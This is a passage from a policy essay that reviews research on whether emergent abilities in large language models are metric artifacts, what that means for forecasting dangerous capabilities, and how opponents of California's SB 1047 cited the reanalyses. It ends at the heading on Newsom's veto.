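*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Leonardo Berti and two colleagues, sets out the most detailed criticisms. Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic, because it can count a large numerical error as a small one. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Still, a model that gets more digits right than a smaller one has probably learned something, and Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know whether such learning is gradual.

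Another criticism concerns the graphs. To show that exact-match accuracy improves smoothly, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted it on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 1 to 10 per cent looks as large as one from 10 to 100. Berti and colleagues point out that accuracy on the longer answers still goes from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 between the last two models, and suggest that this is a jump. The rise is sharp by any ordinary standard, but the logarithmic graph is relevant to predictability because it shows small models making measurable progress beforehand. Berti and colleagues have a stronger objection, which is that Schaeffer and colleagues never test statistically how well their formula fits the data.

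Berti and colleagues also dispute the count of metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues used an emergence score, which divides the total gain across model sizes by the typical gain between neighbouring sizes. According to Berti and colleagues, they required a score above 100. In the survey's example, four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent on a task would have an emergence score of only 8.5, because the total gain of 85 points is divided by a typical step of 10. The survey suggests that scores from 20 to 100 might reasonably count too, though its own example would still fall short. A lower threshold might add metrics to the five, but it would not affect the hand-sorted list, in which jumps appeared under only four.

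The survey's last objection is that performance on some tasks, including translation from French to English, jumps even when the metric gives partial credit. The translation example is weaker than it looks because the usual metric, BLEU, is neither continuous nor linear, as Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix. BLEU counts runs of up to four words that match a reference translation, so a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no run of four.

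### A threshold in the loss

The published models were too far apart in scale to show whether jumps in performance survive better scoring, so Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained their own for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. These had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The team saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens of training and gave the copies twelve tests in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text.

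When they plotted scores against loss instead of size, the results for all the models fell on roughly the same curve for each test. A small model trained on more text did as well as a larger one with the same loss. On eight tests the scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, and maths word problems in each language. (Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, so 2.2 is about 3.2 on the scale used above.)

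They rescored the two sets of exam questions with continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. The probability that the models gave to the right option stayed at chance until the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but before the threshold it was never better than 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options 25 per cent without knowing anything. The score can therefore improve while a model merely becomes less confident in wrong answers, which might also account for some of the smoothness in the LaMDA results.

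Scores climbed gradually past the threshold rather than jumping. The continuous metrics covered only the exam questions, and the maths word problems still required exact answers. Du and colleagues warn that the figure of 2.2 depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, and that larger models may not have further thresholds.

Gu and colleagues found a sharper transition in a 2025 experiment described by Berti and colleagues. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up too small a share of the text, a model learned almost none of the facts in them, even after training on each one thousands of times. Above a critical share, or a critical model size, it began to learn them, and the change was visible in the loss itself, which has no pass/fail threshold. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. In their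 account, training uses a model's capacity for whatever reduces the loss most, so the model doesn't learn rare facts until it is large enough.

Their explanation yields a formula for how often a fact must appear before a model of a given size learns it. The formula held for facts drawn from Wikipedia and for several families of open models. In this case the transition was sharp but predictable, so it supports only the sharpness part of the original idea of emergence.

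### The part played by chance

A model's parameters start at random values, and the developer of a large model usually trains it once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of each model, each from a different random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 copies of each size of small model to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

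At many sizes, the copies split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that could not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy within the successful group. A researcher who trains only one model of each size can't see this. If the small model happens to fall in the failing group and the next size up in the successful one, the graph shows a jump. Other seeds can produce a nearly straight line, and Zhao and colleagues found examples of both on a counting task.

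One change was abrupt. No run succeeded until the models had a minimum capacity, such as three layers, and at that size a group of successful runs appeared immediately. The most common result jumped only at a larger size, so a single run per size would have put the minimum at the wrong size.

The two groups also remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score with no pass mark, each model's loss on the token it predicted worst. Sceptics could object that this metric is less forgiving than an average over all the tokens, but the team partly addressed this with a second experiment. They took language models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset the last layers to random values, and trained 80 copies further on a mixture of news and practice questions for MMLU. When practice questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups,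 and their ordinary loss on the right answers also clustered. Every copy of a model three times the size ended up in the better group.

Most of the failing group had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form, so the experiment measured grasp of the format more than knowledge. The models were also tiny or partly rebuilt, since nobody could afford to train a frontier model 80 times. No one knows whether chance matters as much in frontier models.

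These results may explain a study that seems to contradict them. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of openly available models (1,186 and 4,569 models) on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. The curves were continuous, though some went up and down, and on three benchmarks scores fell among the largest models. But an average over thousands of different models would look smooth even if each family jumped, provided that they jumped at different model sizes. Zhao and colleagues saw this on a small scale, where the average moved gradually but the individual results did not.

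### Predicting scores with smoother metrics

If the jumps were only metric artifacts, continuous scoring should make the next model's results easier to predict, and the 2023 paper recommended it for that purpose. A year later, its three authors and six others tested how well this works on multiple-choice questions in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They used five families of open models and twelve benchmarks, and measured how closely the models' results on each question followed training compute.

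"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" starts with the loss on the right answer and converts it step by step into an ordinary test score. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the loss followed compute closely, with a correlation above 0.75, for about 90 per cent of the questions. Comparing the right option's probability with those of the wrong options cut that share to about 40 per cent. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered it further, and using the Brier score did not restore it. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

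Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40 per cent. It gets the question right if it spreads the other 60 per cent evenly over three wrong options, but wrong if it gives one of them more than 40 per cent. Errors in forecasting these probabilities do not cancel out over many questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that probabilities on right and wrong options tend to rise together, which might make such forecasts possible. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The study covered only multiple-choice tests and models of up to about 13 billion parameters.

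Other researchers have tried to forecast jumps, with some success. Berti and colleagues summarise work in which Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, noted the size at which the models could then do it, and used this to estimate how large a model would need to be to do the task without the extra training. The method works only for models up to four times larger. GPT-3's largest version was 13 times the size of the next largest, so the method would not have covered that gap. Ye and colleagues trained a program to predict BIG-Bench results from earlier ones, and found emergent abilities harder to predict than others but still partly predictable.

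### Many new abilities or one general one

At the 2024 ACL conference on computational linguistics, Lu and colleagues asked what produces emergent abilities, regardless of whether they appear suddenly or gradually as models grow. Most of the 2022 evidence came from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes solved examples. A model might succeed because it has learned to reason about the task, or only because it can work out the pattern from the examples, a skill called in-context learning.

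Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Lu and colleagues varied three things that earlier studies had often combined: solved examples in the prompt, chain-of-thought prompting, and instruction tuning, a form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions. Without the examples, the models did only slightly better than chance on 20 of the 22 tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words, which relies on skill with language. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning, and that instruction tuning improves performance without producing genuine reasoning.

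Lu and colleagues' explanation is compatible with a real jump in capability. In-context learning changes what a model can do whichever metric is used, and larger models tend to be better at it. If they are right, the long list of separate abilities is mostly one general ability, in-context learning, combined with the model's memory and command of language.

A later experiment supports the importance of in-context learning. Elhady and colleagues (2025), also described in the survey, continued training the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on Basque text. One copy saw only Basque, and the other also saw 20 per cent English. Both became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the copy that saw some English had a sudden gain in test scores, of eight points. The Basque-only copy had lost nearly all its in-context learning within the first 2,000 training steps. Du and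 colleagues had claimed that equal loss means equal ability only for models trained on the same text, and this experiment shows that the relationship can fail when the training text differs.

Berti and colleagues question whether the findings of Lu and colleagues still apply, since newer models do far better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 96.4 per cent on a set of school maths problems. This does not directly refute the findings, because a model could score highly either by reasoning or by following patterns. But Lu and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so their conclusion cannot be assumed to apply to such models.

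### Points of agreement and dispute

Researchers on both sides accept that strict scoring can create a jump or make one look sharper, and that the average loss improves smoothly even when scores do not. Few would now treat a steep accuracy curve as enough evidence for an emergent ability. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that all jumps are artifacts, and several later studies have found thresholds or clusters that remain under continuous metrics.

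These studies disagree about how common the remaining jumps are. Settling the question would require rescoring the full list of abilities from 2022 on closely spaced models with repeated training runs, which none of them did. Du and colleagues trained models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues used models of at most 1.5 billion. Outsiders cannot repeat such experiments on frontier models, because developers seldom release intermediate versions and nobody trains the same model many times.

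Researchers also dispute the meaning of "emergent". Du and colleagues define it by loss instead of model size, calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue, according to Berti and colleagues, that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent. They reserve the word for cases in which a simpler mechanism forms inside the network and explains the new behaviour.

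Researchers have begun to find such mechanisms. Yang and colleagues (2025) identified a three-stage process that three families of language models use for abstract patterns, such as recognising that "dog, cat, dog" has the form A, B, A. Early parts of the network replace the words with abstract symbols, middle parts continue the pattern in symbols, and later parts turn the result back into a word. The process appeared in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but the four versions of the older GPT-2, which have at most 1.5 billion, lacked a robust form of the first stage. According to the survey, nobody has looked for a mechanism behind most of the 137 abilities on the 2022 list.

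## Whether the reanalyses weaken the case for regulation

The claim that scoring created the sudden gains is about measurement, but it bears on premise 1, that new frontier models can have dangerous abilities nobody foresaw. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Rylan Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about the "black-box models with emergent capabilities" mentioned in the open letter of March 2023.

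To refute premise 1 this way, a critic must argue that the jumps are artifacts of the metrics, that abilities therefore grow smoothly, that researchers can therefore forecast them, and that premise 1 is therefore false. Any of these steps could be wrong.

### Smooth growth without warning

Metric choice explains some jumps but not all. Besides the thresholds that Du and colleagues found, there is a case in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a May 2023 reply to the sceptics by Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper on emergence. On a task that involves converting text to and from phonetic symbols, the loss on the answers, a continuous measure, still bent sharply away from its earlier trend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found jumps on two multiple-choice tests even when they scored models by the probability assigned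 to the right answer. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, praised the Stanford paper for breaking down multistep tasks, but said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (February 2024) that "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage".

Even smooth growth would not be enough for a forecast. Wei imagined that developers had trained a model at every possible size, so that no gaps in the data could hide gradual progress. Scores might still stay flat up to some size and then start to rise, and nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. He contrasted GPT-4's loss on some tests, which can be predicted from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, with behaviours that cannot be predicted even from models trained with half the compute.

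A forecaster therefore needs a measure that changes before the ability appears. Sanmi Koyejo, the Stanford paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that the transition was "much more predictable than people give it credit for". His critics doubted that anyone could pick the right measure beforehand.

### Choosing the measure in advance

Anderljung and colleagues answered the Stanford paper in Appendix B of their 2023 white paper, citing Wei's reply. They first argued that exact success is often what matters. People judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes, and a solution to a maths problem by whether the answer is right. Wei made a similar point: someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 does little to show whether a model can add.

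This explains why a jump in capability matters to users, but such a jump can still be foreseeable. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily with training, while her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Only clearing the hurdle counts in a race, but a coach who records her heights can predict roughly when she will do it.

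Anderljung and colleagues' second argument is stronger. The coach knows to measure height, but the right continuous measure of a model's ability is often unknown in advance, and different measures give different forecasts. Suppose a problem requires dividing 12 by 3, and one model answers 5 while another multiplies and answers 36. The first model's answer is closer to the correct answer of 4, but the second model's only mistake may have been choosing the wrong operation. A forecaster who scores by distance from the correct answer and one who scores by method would disagree about which model is nearer to solving such problems.

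Wei accepted that a smooth substitute would be "very significant" if it could predict exact success, but he had seen no substantial evidence of one. His own team had seen the loss improve before the scores did, but could not use this to predict the scores of larger models. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

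The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its explainer, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that the Stanford researchers devised their smooth metrics after others had discovered the jumps. Their work shows that a suitable measure existed, but not that anyone would have chosen it beforehand.

### A correct forecast that misses the danger

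A regulator could have the right measure and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose officials want to know whether the next model will be able to break into a practice computer network. Researchers score smaller models on the individual steps of such a task, find that accuracy rises smoothly, and correctly predict from the trend that the next model will get 95 per cent of steps right.

The model's chance of completing the whole task still depends on how many steps there are, as in the formula for exact-match scores:

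| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 30-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 48% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.97 | 74% | 40% |

If officials believe that the task takes 30 steps, they will expect a model that gets 95 per cent of steps right to fail about four times in five. If the task can be done in 10 steps, the model will succeed more often than not. Small errors in the predicted accuracy matter too. On the 30-step task, a model that gets 97 per cent of steps right instead of 95 succeeds almost twice as often.

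The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that a single failure ruins the attempt. Real tasks can break both assumptions. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than the success rates in the table. Failures may also cluster on the networks that a model understands badly. In the extreme case, the same accuracy per step gives a success rate of 95 per cent on a 30-step task instead of 21 per cent.

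Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by studying how errors are related, if they know what the steps are. Barak doubts that they usually will, because people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation study in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The models did not seem to help, and it would be hard to design a simple continuous measure that showed at what size a future model would start to help.

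### Forecasts since 2023

Forecasting an ability is easier when models already have some of it. Snell and colleagues note that predictions can be highly accurate once models perform above chance and are improving steadily. But there was no known method for predicting when an ability would appear while every existing model still performed at chance.

Their own method handles this harder case by giving small models extra training. With more training, the ability appeared in weaker models. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to estimate the threshold for a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. On four standard tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the actual one, measured in loss. They could check these predictions because larger open models had already shown a jump on the tests. To use the method for a dangerous ability, a developer would have to train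 models on examples of the dangerous task, perhaps several hundred of them.

Changes inside a model may also give warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed. Each suddenly learned induction, the ability to recognise a sequence from earlier in the text and continue it the same way. A simpler component, which looks back one token, formed first. Its appearance almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models would learn induction, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15 per cent of the run. Training loss predicted the order just as well, but only about 50 steps ahead, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

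This is good evidence for part of the critics' case, since a sudden ability turned out to be predictable. Howe also fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new configurations, where the ability appeared within the stated interval in 19 of 20 cases. But this is a preprint by a single author, the models had two layers, and Howe claims success only for named abilities whose inner precursors researchers already know. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each correction shifts the parameters, the gap between warning and ability more than doubled, and the fixed interval had to be replaced with a proportional one. Howe also built an artificial language in which the early component was useful for other reasons. In that language, the component gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could never learn induction, and only a combination of signals avoided this.

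Average performance across many tests is easier to predict than performance on a single test. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who found that continuous scoring did not make multiple-choice results predictable, cite work showing clearer trends when researchers combine dozens of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models on a common scale of ability and, by extending the trend, projects a gain over three years about twice the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Even if the average stays on trend, it is little help in predicting which abilities the next training method will improve.

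### Surprises that better metrics would not prevent

Even if researchers solved all these problems and could forecast any ability they chose to measure, Premise 1 would still hold, because it covers every dangerous ability that nobody foresaw, whatever the reason. Better metrics would mainly prevent surprises of the unforeseen kind (a).

Forecasts would not reveal undetected abilities (b). CSET notes that "we can't predict capabilities that we didn't think to measure". Forecasts would also miss abilities added later (c), because the curve reflects only the techniques available when researchers drew it. A new technique such as chain-of-thought prompting can raise a model's performance well above the curve. Both problems exist whether or not abilities grow in jumps.

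Better measurement would help somewhat with early abilities (d), but a smooth curve can still be steeper than people expect. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021 the forecasters dramatically underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests by 2022, though their next forecasts were much better. Even someone who knows how much compute an ability needs must guess when a developer will be able to afford it. Bengio and colleagues report that training methods seem to become about three times more efficient each year, though the figure could be anywhere from two to six. Over three years, the compute needed for the same result would fall eightfold at the low end and 216-fold at the high end.

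Better forecasting could make undisclosed abilities (e) a larger problem. Developers have the intermediate versions and small-scale results that good forecasts require, so as the methods improve, the gap between what a developer knows and what its regulator knows may grow.

### Waiting for warning signs

The reanalyses support a more modest argument than the claim that premise 1 is false. If continuous measures give reliable warning of a dangerous ability, governments could increase a developer's duties as its model's scores rise, instead of imposing heavy duties on every model that could conceivably have the ability. A developer might at first only have to report its model's scores on an agreed measure. Outside testing would become mandatory if the model passed a set level, and at a higher level the developer would need stronger safeguards before release.

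This is attractive because it ties the burden to evidence, and researchers have begun to suggest suitable signals. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predicting uplift, the extra harm a person could do with a model's help, from scores on public tests:

U = β₁·B₁ + β₂·B₂ + … + βₙ·Bₙ

In the formula, U is the uplift, each B is a test score, and each β is a weight that researchers fit to earlier experiments with human participants. Such experiments can take months, and new models appear much faster, so the formula could give regulators an early estimate of uplift. The useful tests might differ between biology and cyberattacks. The formula is only a proposal, and it would miss danger that rose suddenly while the test scores rose slowly.

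Triggers also need enough time to work. Howe's signal typically appeared 84 per cent of the way to the ability's arrival. If that proportion held for a frontier model that gained an ability 90 days into training, the warning would come about two weeks earlier. A developer could pause the run or tighten security in that time, but a government could not write new rules, so it would need the rules and the testers in place beforehand.

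In separate experiments on simple networks, Howe found that the monitor best at avoiding false alarms under ordinary training failed worst when the training method changed. An old trigger is least trustworthy when a developer tries a new method, which is when regulators would most need a warning.

Graduated triggers would therefore replace some advance duties but depend on others. Somebody has to measure every model that might pass the first level, and developers have to disclose the results. Otherwise a regulator could not tell a model that stayed below the trigger from one that nobody had measured.

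### What advocates should revise

Advocates should stop citing sudden jumps unless they can show that no other measure gave warning. This affects the 2023 open letter more than the white paper, because the letter's signatories used unpredictability to justify a halt, while Anderljung and colleagues also relied on limited testing and later enhancements. The reanalyses do not undermine the UK government's more cautious claim that nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities a model would gain.

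Forecasting also deserves more money and attention than it had in 2023. In their reply, Anderljung and colleagues called for research into predicting abilities before training, so that governments could target their rules better. Regulators could start by asking developers for partial-credit scores and results from smaller models, as well as a final pass rate.

Given the reanalyses, the case for regulating a broad range of models depends on the ability in question. If researchers have a measure that has predicted an ability in new models and under new training methods, lawmakers have good reason to exempt models far below the danger level from duties aimed at that ability. If researchers have no such measure, as seems to be true for planning a biological attack, the reanalyses give no reason to narrow the rules.

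Most of the case for testing before release, re-testing afterwards and disclosure still stands, because these measures address the undetected (b), added (c) and undisclosed (e) kinds of surprise.

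## How opponents of frontier AI laws used the reanalyses

The reanalyses support at most a narrowing of some duties, but two universities announced research on emergent abilities as grounds to stop worrying, so the public heard a stronger message. In August 2024, opponents of SB 1047, California's bill on frontier models, used both findings in letters urging state leaders to reject it. Those letters are the clearest cases of direct use, and each mentions the research in only one sentence or footnote. Opponents argued far more often that the science of AI safety was too young to support a law. Several also argued that nobody can know a model's abilities before training it, which is close to what the bill's supporters believed.

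### Two university announcements

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published an article by Katharine Miller on 8 May 2023, ten days after Schaeffer and colleagues posted their paper. Miller contrasted the paper's result with the pause letter and concluded that nobody needed to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Schaeffer told her that AGI might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

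Schaeffer and colleagues found measures on which performance improved smoothly, but only for short tasks that larger models could already do. They did not test any ability that no model yet had. Schaeffer also told Miller that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but the paper claims this only for some abilities. Neither Schaeffer nor Miller drew any conclusion about legislation.

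The second announcement came from the University of Bath (2024), which in August 2024 publicised a study by Lu and colleagues attributing emergent abilities to in-context learning. According to the press release, language models remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", and they pose no existential threat to humanity because they "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills". Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author at Bath, said it would be premature to regulate on the basis of perceived existential threats.

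Lu and colleagues found that models did little better than chance on most tasks when the prompt contained no solved examples. It follows that language models cannot threaten humanity only if a dangerous ability requires complex reasoning without instructions and nobody will supply the instructions. But a person who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack has good reason to supply them, and scaffolding can give a model fresh instructions at each step. Even the press release says that people can misuse the technology.

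According to the release, models are also "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grow. That may be true of growth alone, but reasoning models, which developers make through post-training, soon led the field. Whether these models truly reason is debatable, but a regulator mainly needs to know what they can do.

The Technical University of Darmstadt, which led the study, was more careful. The headline of its *LLMs* (2024) describes independent, complex thinking as "not (yet) possible", and the text reports that there is no evidence for it. Iryna Gurevych, who led the project, warned even in the Bath release that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

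Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, repeated the policy advice, urging governments to concentrate on existing threats such as fake news. He listed "the enactment of California's AI safety law" among the actions that fear of an existential threat had helped to bring about, but Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the previous September.

### What SB 1047 would have required

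Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 to cover models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million of computing to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted in June that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of that compute. The bill therefore concerned models that the committee called "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

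An early version of the bill let developers avoid most of the duties if, before training, they could give reasonable assurance that the model would have no "hazardous capability". The definition included abilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model, so developers had to anticipate those too (c). The committee removed this exemption in June. Its members thought it made little sense to exempt some models above the threshold when the bill's premise was that all such models were risky.

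Both houses passed a milder version, summarised in Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, publish it in redacted form, guard against unauthorised access and be able to shut down any copies they controlled. Before using or releasing a model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and add safeguards. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. The bill would have required disclosure and testing, but developers would not have needed a licence.

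| Point | Earlier versions | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Judging abilities before training | Exemption for developers who could give assurance of no hazardous capability | No exemption |
| Standard for preventing critical harm | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements in safety certificates | Criminal penalties for perjury | No criminal penalties |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The attorney general, with a state agency updating the compute thresholds |

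In arguing for early action, the committee quoted the Center for New American Security, a think tank, on the slowness of lawmaking, the speed at which models spread and "the difficulty in predicting the capabilities of new AI systems for specific tasks". It also quoted the pause letter, but not the passage about emergent capabilities. Since sudden jumps were not among its reasons, an opponent who proved that every jump was a metric artifact would not have refuted most of its case.

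### The two letters

Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, Democratic members of Congress from California, cited the Stanford paper in a letter to the speaker of the State Assembly on 19 August 2024 (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They wrote that AI safety was an unsolved technical challenge and that the field disagreed about "scope, taxonomies, and definitions". In a footnote they gave what they called a major example, writing that a report had found "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models and that Schaeffer and colleagues had debunked it by "rigorous statistical analysis".

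The footnote is wrong about the research. "Sparks of artificial general intelligence" comes from the title of a 2023 Microsoft paper about GPT-4, a model that Schaeffer and colleagues did not rescore. They also never claimed to have debunked emergence as a whole, and Berti and colleagues fault them for a lack of statistical testing. The footnote also does little to help the letter's argument. Lofgren and Eshoo concluded that such a restrictive law lacked an "evidentiary basis", but a discredited report on emergence would support that conclusion only if the bill had relied on emergence.

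Eight days later, eight organisations used the Bath research in a letter to Newsom, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). The signatories included NetChoice, TechFreedom and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. They called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical" and cited "the latest independent academic research" for the claim that language models cannot acquire new skills and pose no existential threat. Their reference leads to ScienceDaily, which republishes press releases, not to the study.

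SB 1047 covered critical harms that need not threaten humanity's survival, including a mass-casualty weapon made with a model's help and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage. Only one of the specific harms it listed, serious crimes that a model commits autonomously, resembles the danger that the Bath researchers dismissed. The signatories left out the researchers' warning about misuse, the risk that the bill's provisions on weapons and cyberattacks addressed.

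### The claim that the science is too young

On 7 August, before either of those letters, Lofgren wrote to Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she objected that the bill based developers' liability on evaluations and guidance that did not yet exist. She cited a July 2024 report by part of the US Commerce Department, which advised the government to monitor models whose parameters anyone can download, but not to restrict them for the time being. Monitoring is a sensible policy if warning signs come early enough. The reanalyses were relevant to whether they do, but Lofgren did not make that connection and cited no study of emergence.

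Opponents cited her letter for longer than they cited either study. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, reported it within two days, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited it in its own letter to Newsom. CalChamber also publicised a statement in which researchers at Californian universities criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from a group of AI developers and users, called the requirements "technically infeasible".

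The immaturity of the science is a fair objection to penalties for misjudging a risk, but a weaker one to duties to test and publish, which would produce some of the missing evidence. It also undermines the Bath release, because tests too crude to confirm that a model is dangerous cannot confirm that it is safe either.

### Unpredictability as an argument against the bill

Other opponents agreed with premise 1 and used it to argue against the bill. In April the Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that developers would have to rule out hazards "before the capabilities of a model are even truly knowable". The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer must train a model to test it, but under the bill could not train it before judging it safe. Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher quoted in Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, thought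 the bill reflected a naive view of what anyone can do before training a model.

Opponents were right about the early version of the bill, since a model can't be tested before it is trained. The June amendments removed the exemption that caused the catch-22, although in August CalChamber still described the bill as requiring a safety determination before training. A smaller difficulty remained, because developers still had to specify which tests would give reasonable assurance about a model they had not yet built.

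The Chamber of Progress argued in April that nobody could know a model's abilities in advance. In August it signed the letter that quoted the Bath research, according to which models are predictable. These positions are compatible if the group meant that nobody can list a model's abilities beforehand but that no language model will threaten humanity's survival. But if developers cannot know a model's abilities in advance, there is a good case for requiring them to test it once it exists.

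Predictability was a minor theme in the campaign. Context Fund, which also signed the veto letter, collected statements against the bill from 23 people and groups. Only Stanley's clearly relies on the argument that a model's abilities can't be known before training, and none mentions emergent abilities. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI research team Google Brain, said that the prospect of human extinction had "little basis in reality". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told policymakers to ignore "fringe AI doomers". Neither mentions a study in the quoted remarks. The collection is not a representative sample, but campaigners had good reason to include research that helped them.

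Fortune (2024) reported that critics including Ng, LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li found the bill vague and objected that it regulated models instead of their uses. Li co-directs Stanford HAI, so she was better placed than most to use the reanalysis, but her published case, as CalChamber summarised it, was that the penalties and the shutdown rule would harm open-source developers and academics, and that no developer can predict every use of a model. Open-source development was a common concern, raised in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024) and in an earlier coalition letter on the R Street Institute's website, which warned that the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier.

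The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made seven objections in a 14-page letter, ranging from the burden on start-ups to the shutdown rule. Only two involve uncertainty about a model. The more important one is about a certificate in which a company's officers would have to describe, under penalty of perjury, the harms a model might reasonably cause. The firm predicted that lawyers would advise officers to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. The same problem could arise under any disclosure rule that punishes omitting a risk more heavily than exaggerating one.

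### The supporters' replies

Supporters mostly replied that the bill asked for little. The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it contained no licensing regime. An *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* compared AI to food, medicines and buildings, whose makers often have to test them before release. The Assembly committee added that the assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do. Kohler reports that Wiener answered Lofgren's complaint that the bill neglected present harms, such as deepfakes, by pointing to other bills on those subjects. Brookings, a Washington research organisation, found that opponents had also spread false claims about the bill, including claims about perjury and the shutdown rule.

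Anthropic's reply bears most directly on predictability. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, but Anthropic gave it measured support after legislators adopted some of its suggested amendments. The company said its work with biodefence and cyber experts showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps in "as little as 1-3 years". This argument works just as well if abilities grow smoothly. The estimate also looks reasonable for cyber skills, since Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release about a year and a half later.

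### Newsom's veto

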